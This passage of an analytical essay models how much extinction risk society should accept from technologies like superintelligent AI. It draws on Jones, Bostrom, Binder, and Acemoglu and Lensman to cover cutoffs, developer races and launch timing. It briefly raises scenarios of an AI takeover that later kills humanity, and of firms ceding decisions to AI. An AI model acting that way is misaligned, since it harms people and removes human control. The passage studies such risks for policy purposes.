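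Priority for the worse off usually favours the gamble, since poor people gain most. If only the poorest group counts, the cutoff is 16.7 percent. A milder form of priority, which adds the square roots of expected utilities, gives 8.3 percent, as does Fleurbaey's method with square roots. But a planner who takes the square root of each final utility and then averages over outcomes has a cutoff of 4.2 percent and so refuses the gamble. Death is the worst outcome, so this planner is more averse to it than the people are. The same planner would refuse a 5 percent risk even if everyone had average consumption and wanted to accept. Fleurbaey considers it hard to justify overruling people in this way when no inequality is at stake.

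| Way of deciding | Highest acceptable risk | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree to accept | 0.7% | Refuse |
| Priority applied to final utilities | 4.2% | Refuse |
| Majority vote | 7.7% | Accept |
| Sum of utilities | 8.0% | Accept |
| Priority applied to expected utilities | 8.3% | Accept |
| Only the worst off count | 16.7% | Accept |

Under a unanimity rule, the default determines who has the veto. If the technology needs permission, the most cautious group can block it. If developers may proceed unless everyone agrees to stop them, the poorest group can prevent a ban, and the technology goes ahead at any risk up to 16.7 percent. Differences in age and health can also cause such conflicts, since Bostrom argues that old and sick people have more reason than others to want an early launch.

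### Compensation and redistribution

Economists often defend a policy that hurts some people by pointing out that the winners could compensate the losers. That defense fails here. After a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Rheinberger and Treich note that compensation can fail even after smaller disasters, because firms may not have enough capital to pay and courts may not survive. Paying the rich group in advance would not work either. With γ = 2, people at ten times the average would refuse a risk above 1.4 percent even for unlimited consumption, so no payment could make them accept 5 percent.

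Compensation does work in the other direction, because the rich can pay the others to refuse the technology. At the current American average consumption of $61,285 a year, a rich person would give up as much as $459,000 a year to avoid the gamble. To a person in the poor group, the gamble is worth as much as a sure rise in consumption of about $16,500 a year, and to someone with average consumption, it is worth as much as a sure rise of $13,000. If each rich person paid one member of each other group slightly more than these amounts for as long as society refused the technology, all three groups would be better off than with the gamble.

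A cost-benefit analysis that adds up what people would pay would therefore reject the technology, although the sum of utilities favours it. The results differ because an extra dollar adds much less to a rich person's utility. The analysis identifies a real opportunity only if the rich actually make the payments. Otherwise, it gives the most influence to people who are already well off.

Permanent redistribution could make poor people unwilling to gamble on the technology. With γ = 2, anyone who consumes more than 1.5 times the American average refuses a 5 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for doubled consumption. Raising the other two groups to that level would take 15 percent of the rich group's consumption. The rich group's utility would fall from 6.90 to 6.88, still well above the 6.60 it would expect from the gamble. The poor group's utility would rise from 5 to 6.33, which is better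 than the 6 it would reach if the technology succeeded. All three groups would then refuse, including the poor group, which had wanted to gamble because it had no safer way to escape poverty.

This depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If there were nine poor people for every rich person, bringing them all to 1.5 times the average would take nine tenths of the rich person's consumption, and the rich person would then want the technology too. Heavy taxes might also reduce what the society produces. Payments that depend on refusal would take only about a quarter of the rich person's consumption, but the poor would have to trust the rich to keep paying.

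In the experiments Keller and Sarin report in their 1988 article *Equity in Social Risk*, people judged the fairness of a risk partly by who benefits. Sharing the gains from a technology more equally widens the disagreement between the rich and poor groups, although sharing existing wealth narrows it. If a successful technology gave each group an equal share of the extra consumption, instead of doubling what each already had, the poor group's cutoff would rise from 16.7 to 26 percent and the rich group's would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 percent.

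### When a few developers decide

In practice the decision may not belong to voters or a planner. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. In a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. For a society at the American average with γ = 2, a 10 percent risk exceeds the cutoff for doubling consumption, and a 20 percent risk exceeds the 14.3 percent cutoff for unlimited consumption. The comparison is rough, because AI might lengthen lives and because the estimates cover everything that might go wrong, not the effect of one company's decision.

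A selfish developer does not necessarily take too much risk. A developer who shared equally in the gains and had the same preferences as everyone else would also die in the catastrophe, and so would choose the planner's cutoff, for the same reason that N cancels. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives three ways in which a developer's aims can differ from a regulator's: the developer may be less averse to risk, ignore harm to others, or receive an outsized share of the gains.

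Risk tolerance matters most when the danger is extinction. Suppose a developer already consumes ten times the American average and would become 100 times richer if the technology worked. With γ = 2, the developer would accept a risk of only 1.4 percent, because the extra wealth adds so little utility. With log utility, the figure is 36 percent. Moral views can also affect how much risk someone accepts. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs. Someone who gives such a future unlimited value would accept almost any risk, but this does not show how many developers hold this view or act on it.

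More developers also mean more chances for one of them to make a mistake. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent and every developer shares the planner's cutoff of 7.7 percent. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of estimating the risk to be below the cutoff, the chance of a launch is 20 percent with one developer, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. This problem, often called the unilateralist's curse, arises even if everyone has good intentions.

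Competition can lead to excessive risk even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose two firms can each launch a version of the technology, and each launch carries an independent 5 percent risk of extinction. One launch doubles the public's consumption, and a second adds nothing to it. An owner's consumption rises eightfold if only their firm launches, fourfold if both firms launch, and twofold if only the rival does. Everyone starts with the average American's consumption, but the owners have log utility and the public has γ = 2. The table gives expected utilities.

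| Who launches | This firm's owner | Each member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Only the rival | 6.36 | 6.18 |
| Only this firm | 7.68 | 6.18 |
| Both firms | 6.67 | 5.87 |

Each owner does better by launching, whether or not the rival does, so both firms launch and the total risk is 9.75 percent. A planner concerned with the public would allow only one launch. When the second firm launches, its owner gains 0.31 units and each member of the public loses 0.31. The owner ignores the public's total loss, which in a population of millions is millions of times as large as the owner's gain.

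If the owners also had γ = 2, neither would want to join a rival that had already launched, because their own extra risk of death would outweigh the profit. But cautious owners can still end up in a race if holding back does not make them safer. Suppose the risk is 20 percent once anyone launches, however many firms do. An owner with γ = 2 then expects 6 if neither firm launches, 5.5 from launching alone, 5.4 if both launch and 5.2 if only the rival launches. Each owner does better by matching the other's choice, so although both prefer that nobody launches, each needs to be confident that the other will wait.

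The AI researcher David Krueger described a situation like this when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that this is possible (testimony on openparliament.ca). If he is right, an agreement might be enough if each side could check that the others were keeping it, since none of the owners in this example would gain by breaking it. In the example with log utility, owners would gain by breaking an agreement, so it would also need penalties.

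Competition can also weaken safeguards after a launch. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes firms that want people to make important decisions but hand those decisions to AI because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator charge a fixed fee for risky development and set a hard limit on how far it can go. Below the limit, the developer pays no extra tax for continuing, and so has a strong reason to stop if it discovers a danger. The limit guards against what they call weak optimism, in which a developer may become just confident enough to continue as time passes without a disaster, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. The regulator can raise the limit if it learns that the technology is safer than it seemed. Their model has a single developer, so in a race the limit would have to apply to every rival, including those in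 other countries.

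## When society chooses how long to run the risk and when to start

A regulator who can set a hard limit on the use of a risky technology still has to decide where to set it. The cutoffs in earlier sections apply only when society must take the whole gamble or none of it. If society can use the technology for a while and then stop, it should weigh the gain from each further year against that year's danger. If research is making the technology safer, society also has to choose when to start.

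### Growth as Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, Jones compares economic growth to Russian roulette. Almost every new idea raises consumption, but there is a tiny chance that one causes mass death. He asks whether a society should at some point decide that it consumes enough and stop playing.

In the basic model, which an earlier section outlined, each generation chooses how fast consumption will grow between the two periods of its life. If consumption grows by a fraction x, from c₀ to c = c₀(1 + x), a person survives to the second period with probability e^(−kx), where k measures how much danger comes with growth. Expected lifetime utility is

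u(c₀) + e^(−kx) × u(c)

Each generation raises x until the extra utility from consumption, u′(c)c₀, equals the extra expected loss of life, k × u(c). In terms of the value of a year of life, v, this condition is

1 + x = 1/(k × v(c))

The next generation starts from the consumption the last one reached. When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so growth slows from one generation to the next and ends when v(c) reaches 1/k.

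Suppose v starts at 6 and k = 0.1, so that raising consumption by 1 percent carries a 0.1 percent chance of death. With γ = 2, the first four generations choose growth of 27, 12, 5 and 3 percent, and consumption levels off at 1.57 times its original level. With log utility, growth slows so gradually that consumption rises about 55-fold before growth stops. When γ is below 1, v settles at 1/(1−γ), and growth continues forever as long as k is below 1 − γ.

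The same equations apply to independent risks, such as those from lead paint and asbestos.

Jones warns that the basic model can be misleading because it assumes a link between growth and death. He also builds a richer model in which scientists can work on either consumption goods or life-saving technologies. In that model, concern for safety might slow growth from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but it never stops growth completely.

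### How long to use a dangerous technology

In his paper on AI, Jones applies similar reasoning to a single technology that society can switch off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and everyone faces a hazard δ. After T years of use, consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors consume the same amount forever after. For N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

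e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ

Running the technology slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × u′(c)c and loses it at the rate δ × u(c). Society should stop when these are equal, which happens at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ

N and ρ cancel, as they do in the one-time gamble. In *Life and Growth*, growth ends once v reaches 1/k. The rule here is equivalent, because g/δ and 1/k both measure growth per unit of risk.

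Jones sets g at 10 percent, which he considers generous to the technology, and v at 6 today. He tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year, values he says he made up. The rows for 0.5 percent in the table below come from the same formula.

| Hazard per year | Curvature γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 11 | 3.0 | 5% |
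| 0.5% | 3 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3% |
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already 6, so society should not start. At 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. For that to happen, consumption must rise by 57 percent if γ = 2, but 55-fold with log utility.

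Curvature therefore affects when society should stop but not whether it should start. For any γ, society should start if the hazard is below a sixth of the growth rate, here about 1.7 percent a year. Only v matters for this choice, as in other small trades between consumption and risk.

A safer technology can carry a higher total risk, because society has reason to use it for longer. When the hazard falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, the total risk rises in every case in the table. With γ = 2, the total risk is at most about 5.4 percent at any hazard. With log utility, it approaches 63 percent as the hazard becomes very small, although the implied gains in consumption are then far larger than is physically possible.

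The model also assumes that consumption stops growing once society switches the technology off. Suppose instead that consumption keeps growing safely at 2 percent a year, and that the effective discount rate is 2 percent, as in the calibration for Jones's one-time cutoffs. With γ = 2, society should start using the technology only if the hazard is below about 0.6 percent a year, so it should refuse the 1 percent hazard that it would otherwise accept for 4.5 years. With log utility and a 1 percent hazard, the best period of use falls from 40 years to 10, and the total risk falls from 33 percent to just under 10 percent. Ordinary growth lowers the one-time cutoffs for the same reason.

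### When to launch

Nothing in these models gives society a reason to wait, since the technology is equally dangerous whenever it is used. Waiting makes sense if research is reducing the danger, but the world may not be safe in the meantime. Bostrom summarises a minimal model by Binder (2021) that weighs the two. Let m be the yearly hazard of extinction without the technology, and let p be the risk of extinction at launch, which falls over time. If a successful launch ends the other dangers and all that matters is getting there, society should maximise

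e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

where t is the launch date. Waiting pays as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, is growing by a larger percentage each year than m. The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal.

If research removes a constant fraction r of the remaining launch risk each year, society should launch once that risk has fallen to

p* = m/(m + r)

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and r at 10 percent, this is about 1 percent. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, it is about 9 percent. If research has stopped making progress and the background hazard continues forever, society should launch the technology at once, however dangerous it is, because extinction is otherwise certain eventually.

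The answer therefore depends on which background dangers count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. For them the main background danger is death from ordinary causes, which is far more likely in any given year than extinction.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person alive today another 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

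(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever p is below 97 percent. This is the same arithmetic as Ord's, with years of life in place of utility. If the technology added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure weights every future year of life equally. Bostrom instead discounts future years at 3 percent, which makes 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and 40 years worth about 18. He also gives extra life-years diminishing value, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics research. This makes the value of a life proportional to its length to the power 0.74, which lowers the cutoff for doubling a person's remaining years from 50 to 40 percent. He writes this parameter as γ, but it measures curvature over discounted, quality-adjusted years of life and is not directly connected to the curvature over consumption.

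The next table shows the cutoffs for launching now instead of never. Apart from the 97.1 percent, they are calculations from his formulas.

| Assumption | No curvature over life-years | Curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| 3% discounting | 44.2% | 35.0% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | 72.1% | 61.1% |

Discounting matters far more than curvature when curvature is 0.26. That curvature also puts no upper limit on the value of a life, so without discounting, a long enough extension of life could still justify any risk short of certain death.

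### How long to wait

Now suppose that people can also launch later, that launching today carries a 20 percent risk and that research reduces the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. At first, a year of delay adds about 29 years to life expectancy by making the launch safer, plus one year of ordinary life. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses an 80 percent chance of another 1,400 years, which lowers life expectancy by 28 years. Waiting is therefore slightly better. After eight months, the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent and the gains and losses from further delay are equal, so launching then is best for people alive today.

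In general, if m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which risk declines, Bostrom's model implies launching when the risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary mortality in place of the hazard of extinction. The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates. The last column adds the curvature of 0.26 to the assumptions of the column before it.

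| Risk today | Yearly cut in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3%, life twice as good | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
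| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

A delay of a few years is enough when research cuts the risk quickly. If research makes hardly any progress, waiting leads to more deaths and barely lowers the risk. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

Discounting lengthens the delay when the only benefit is a longer life, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries while leaving the danger of dying soon almost unchanged. If life after launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But some risks are too high to accept however good life would become. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by 10 percent a year, people should wait while the risk is above 34 percent, because waiting raises their chance of reaching the better life.

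Curvature makes people more willing to wait, but they still launch at risks far above those that a planner with γ = 2 would accept for consumption alone. With curvature, if the risk starts at 50 percent or more and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it has fallen to about 21 percent. If research instead halves the risk every year, they should launch once it has fallen to about 4 percent.

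### Replies to the waiting model

Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Most replies to his post on the forum LessWrong still dispute the view. Jan Kulveit objects that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives can be a reason to hurry as well as to wait, since some people have elderly parents. He leaves the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis.

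Another commenter, habryka, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom replies that governments already give far less weight to people who do not yet exist than to current citizens. That is true, but as habryka points out, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The evidence on what people think is mixed. One reply quotes a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way.

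Someone who gives even modest weight to humanity's survival should wait much longer than the basic model implies, because near the date that is best for present people, waiting longer reduces their life expectancy only slightly. One commenter rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent.

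The 97 percent cutoff also depends on how a planner treats shared risks. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter imagines a technology that kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the rest 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same as in the original gamble, yet almost everyone would find this appalling. The commenter thinks the original gamble is even worse, because the certain version leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom responds that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that some people object to the unequal outcomes of such a lottery. His answer resembles Fleurbaey's reason for preferring a shared fate and raises the same doubt about later generations.

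In several replies, critics ask why only superintelligence should be able to extend life. Suppose ordinary medicine cut the yearly death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 400. In the version without discounting, people should then wait until the launch risk fell to 1.7 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait about 24 years instead of 8 months. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. This is a serious gap, because the case for launching at high risk rests mainly on the assumption that death rates won't fall much without superintelligence.

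Other commenters point out that failure could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used the technology to dominate everyone else. If a tenth of failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the cutoff would fall from 97 percent to 88 percent. It would fall much further if the suffering were more intense, since the scale has no lower limit.

In the basic model, a society that always expects 40 more years of life still launches eventually. A commenter worries that it would postpone the launch every year without end, but the decision to launch depends on the current risk, which falls during the wait. If the society delays for 3 years because the risk is too high, a year later it will have only 2 years left to wait.

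### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

In the waiting models, people know the risk, and it falls over time. People may also learn over time whether there is any danger at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster reveals the harm at some unknown date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology suffers damage. Some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot. The paper suggests AI language models in schools as an example of a use that might be hard to reverse.

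The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will occur. In the paper's numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 percent probability of being harmful, and a harmful technology would cause a disaster after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

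To see when a sector should switch, let O and N be its output with the old and the new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let μ be the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ the rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, h the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and d the damage as a multiple of N. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

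N − O > μ × λ × h × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μ × λ × h is the yearly chance of a disaster from which the sector cannot retreat. The bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is all of the old technology's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Sectors where a disaster would do little harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. Immediate adoption everywhere would leave many sectors unable to switch back if the technology proved dangerous. In the example, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

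### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society can take longer to fully adopt a technology that grows faster, even though faster growth promises larger benefits. With a discount rate of 4 percent, output from the old technology growing at 2 percent and an even chance that society cannot switch back to it, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

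| Damage as a multiple of the sector's output | Adoption if growth is 2.6% | Adoption if growth is 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| 3 | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| 5 | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster growth brings adoption forward in the least dangerous sector and delays it in the others. The delay arises partly because damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. A dollar of yearly damage has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent forever, but $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. Postponing the benefits by a year reduces their present value by about 1.4 percent in the slower case and only 0.2 percent in the faster one. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption at any given date falls to zero.

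This result depends on the assumption that damage grows forever in sectors stuck with a harmful technology. If damage stayed constant, or if society could eventually repair it, faster growth would be a much weaker reason to wait. The planner is also assumed to be risk-neutral. With γ above 1, the benefits of growth would level off, which would further weaken the case for fast adoption.

The model's results depend just as much on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. If only use reveals the danger, society learns nothing by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that experiments in a few sectors might then be best. Experiments can't settle the matter if a single failure would kill everyone, so society would have to learn about the risk of extinction from smaller accidents or from tests that reveal the danger before a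 catastrophe.

Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a technology too early, and they may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. The paper's example is disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but good for the companies' profits. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets firms in other sectors adopt it freely.

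### What happens if society stops

The models disagree about timing largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when society holds back.

| Model | What society controls | What happens if it stops or waits |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, *Life and Growth* (basic model) | How fast consumption grows | The danger from growth ends and consumption stays constant |
| Jones, paper on AI | How long to use the technology | The danger ends and consumption stays constant |
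| Binder | The launch date | Other extinction risks continue while the launch becomes safer |
| Bostrom | The launch date | People keep dying of ordinary causes while the launch becomes safer |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Which sectors adopt, and when | Society learns about the danger, but sectors that have already adopted may be unable to retreat |

Bostrom prefers to compare taking such a risk to surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery is still ill, whereas someone who stops playing roulette is safe. Which comparison fits depends on the technology and on whose survival counts. For a planner concerned with humanity's survival, a pause is harmful only if other extinction risks are high, but for a sick person who cares mainly about their own life, it may be harmful even if humanity is perfectly safe.

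A change to the run-length model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the technology carries a hazard of 2 percent a year and that switching it off removes only half of it, perhaps because others have copied the technology or because it has already done lasting damage. Only the hazard that stopping would remove should count against another year of use, so the rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − δ₀)

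where δ₀ is the hazard that remains after stopping. With growth of 10 percent, society should now behave as if the hazard were 1 percent. If γ = 2, it should use a technology that it would otherwise have refused and run it for 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 9 percent over that time. With log utility it should continue for 40 years, and the risk reaches 55 percent. The remaining hazard of 1 percent a year would then continue after the technology was off. If stopping removed none of the hazard, society would have no reason to stop at all, however dangerous the technology was.

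## When the arrival date is fixed but the technology can be refused

A rule for the best launch date helps only those who can set the date. Suppose instead that a technology will arrive in T years whatever the society does, and that the society must then permanently accept or refuse it. Jones's one-time model covers the case T = 0. The calculations below extend it to later dates and are illustrations, not published results.

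### The cutoff at a later date

Until year T, consumption grows at its ordinary rate g₀, so the society that faces the decision is e^(g₀T) times as rich as today's. Let R stand for the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m. For γ above 1, the future from year T onwards is worth

ū/R − [1/(γ−1)] × e^(−(γ−1)g₀T)/(R + (γ−1)g₀)

if the society refuses. If it accepts a technology that brings infinite consumption, the future is worth (1 − p) × ū/R. The two are equal when

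p*(T) = p*(0) × e^(−(γ−1)g₀T)

where p*(0) is the original cutoff for a technology that is available now. The cutoff therefore falls at the rate (γ−1)g₀ as the arrival date moves later. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, that is 2 percent a year for γ = 2 and 4 percent a year for γ = 3. When γ = 2, the cutoff is 7.1 percent for arrival today and about 3.5 percent for arrival in 35 years. Consumption doubles over those 35 years, which halves the distance between utility and its upper limit, and closing that distance is all that the technology can do.

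For a technology that raises growth to 10 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 to 2.4 percent over the same period. Under log utility, the cutoff falls much more slowly. With v = 6 today, the future from year T is worth (6 + g₀T)/R + g/R², where g is the growth rate from then on. With Jones's figures, the cutoff is 200/(550 + T), which falls from 36 to 34 percent over 35 years and would take 550 years to halve.

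| Arrival | γ = 1, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, infinite consumption | γ = 3, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 36.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| In 10 years | 35.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| In 20 years | 35.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| In 35 years | 34.2% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| In 70 years | 32.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

### Why discounting back to today changes nothing

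Seen from today, everything after year T is weighted by e^(−RT), which is about one half for T = 35. This weight is the same whether people accept or refuse the technology, and so are the years before T.

With γ = 2, infinite consumption and T = 35, refusing is worth 337.6 units measured in year 35, accepting at a 5 percent risk is worth 332.5, and accepting at a 3 percent risk is worth 339.5. Measured today, with the first 35 years included, these values are 325.0, 322.5 and 326.0. The differences are about half as large, but the ranking is the same, so the society should accept a 3 percent risk and refuse a 5 percent risk whichever year it measures from. The discount rate still matters for the years after T, where it determines p*(0).

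The cutoff here is 3.5 percent. Putting today's totals into the formula would give 1.9 percent, because they include the first 35 years, which a catastrophe in year 35 cannot destroy. That lower cutoff would be right if the danger came now and the benefits came in year 35. If the danger comes after the benefits, the cutoff rises. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes how humanity might survive an AI takeover and die out later, for example when the AI discovers a technology that lets it stop producing something people need to live. If people enjoyed infinite consumption from year 35 and the catastrophe came 20 years after that, the cutoff would be 5.3 percent.

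### Which results still hold

The upper limit on utility still caps the risk worth taking, and a later arrival date lowers the acceptable risk because society will be richer by then. Technologies that also lengthen lives are still an exception. If the technology halves mortality as well as bringing infinite consumption, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls only from 30.4 percent today to 27.7 percent in year 35, and it never falls below 25 percent. These figures assume that ordinary medicine makes no progress in the meantime. If the yearly death rate had already fallen from 1 to 0.75 percent by year 35 and would otherwise stay there, a technology that lowered it to 0.5 percent would justify a risk of at most 14.3 percent for the longer lives alone.

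Rules for the best starting date don't apply here, since the society does not choose the date. If acceptance is permanent, rules for how long to run the technology don't apply either. If the society could switch the technology off, part of the run-length rule would still apply, and the society should start only if v is below g/δ, the ratio of growth to yearly hazard. In Jones's example of 10 percent growth at a 1 percent hazard, g/δ is 10. With γ = 2, v rises from 6 today to 13.1 after 35 years of ordinary growth. The society would therefore run this technology for 4.5 years if it appeared today, but would refuse it if it appeared more than 23 years from now, when v would exceed 10.

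### When the society can reconsider

Refusal may not be final. Suppose that the technology stays available after it appears and that research lowers its one-time risk at a rate r per year. A society that refuses now will accept later only if the risk falls faster than the cutoff, which is itself falling at (γ−1)g₀. If the risk starts at p, above the cutoff p*, the time until it reaches the cutoff is

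log(p/p*) / (r − (γ−1)g₀)

Suppose a technology that would bring infinite consumption is available today at a 10 percent risk. With γ = 2, the risk reaches the cutoff after 11 years if it falls by 5 percent a year and after 67 years if it falls by 2.5 percent a year. If it falls by 2 percent a year or less, it never reaches the cutoff. With γ = 3, a risk that falls by 5 percent a year takes 136 years to reach the cutoff. Under log utility, the cutoff for a technology that brings 10 percent growth falls by less than 0.2 percent a year, so the society would eventually accept the technology even if research were very slow.

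The option to reconsider also makes the society stricter from the start, because waiting keeps open the chance of a safer launch. If r is greater than (γ−1)g₀, the best moment to accept is when the risk has fallen to

1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × R/(R + r)

where v is the value of a year of life at that moment. The one-time cutoff has the same form, with (γ−1)g₀ in place of r, and so is higher. For γ = 2 and r = 5 percent, the society should accept today only at a risk below 4.1 percent, compared with 7.1 percent if this were its only chance.

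A technology with a 6 percent risk falls between the two. Accepting it now is worth 329 units and refusing it forever is worth 325, so the society should accept it if the choice is now or never. But waiting about 13 years, until the risk falls to 3.2 percent, is worth 331.

If r is below (γ−1)g₀, the society should accept the technology now or never. The one-time cutoff therefore applies even though the society could reverse a refusal later. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until its risk cannot be lowered further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. In this extension they apply earlier, once the risk falls more slowly than the society's tolerance for it falls.

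The pattern of safety progress matters as well as its average speed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50 percent, and that each year of research removes about one percentage point. The risk at first falls 2 percent a year, no faster than the cutoff at γ = 2. But each point is a growing share of the remaining risk, so the risk later falls much faster than the cutoff and drops below it after about 47 years, at 2.8 percent. If progress instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the society would never accept the technology.

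Bostrom's launch threshold is also a one-time cutoff multiplied by a fraction that shrinks as safety research speeds up. But life before launch never improves in his model, so people's tolerance for risk stays the same and any steady progress eventually leads to a launch. With ordinary growth, a launch is no longer guaranteed when γ is above 1.

In practice a society might keep refusing for other reasons. Bostrom points out that people often discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, so a society could plan to launch in ten years and postpone again when the day came. Even if preferences were consistent, postponement could continue if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, since each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about it where a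 single developer or an international body controls the timing. A temporary refusal could then become permanent even when the risk is one the society ought to accept.

### An uncertain arrival date

If nobody knows the arrival date T, the decision at arrival is no harder, because the society will see when the technology has come and use the cutoff for that date. Forecasts of T matter only for decisions the society must make before then.

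The Economics of p(doom) collects forecasts for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, with dates from 2027 to 2047. Counting from 2026, with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff is 7.0 percent for the earliest date and 4.7 percent for the latest. Raising γ from 2 to 3 has a larger effect than changing the date, lowering the cutoff for the earliest date to 2.5 percent.

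Now suppose the technology has a 1 in 35 chance of appearing each year, so the average wait is 35 years. With γ = 2, the cutoff at arrival averages 4.2 percent, compared with 3.5 percent when arrival in year 35 is certain, because early arrivals raise the average more than late ones lower it.

The result changes again if the society must commit in advance to accepting or refusing the technology whenever it comes. If λ is the yearly chance of arrival, the cutoff is

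p*(0) × (λ + R)/(λ + R + (γ−1)g₀)

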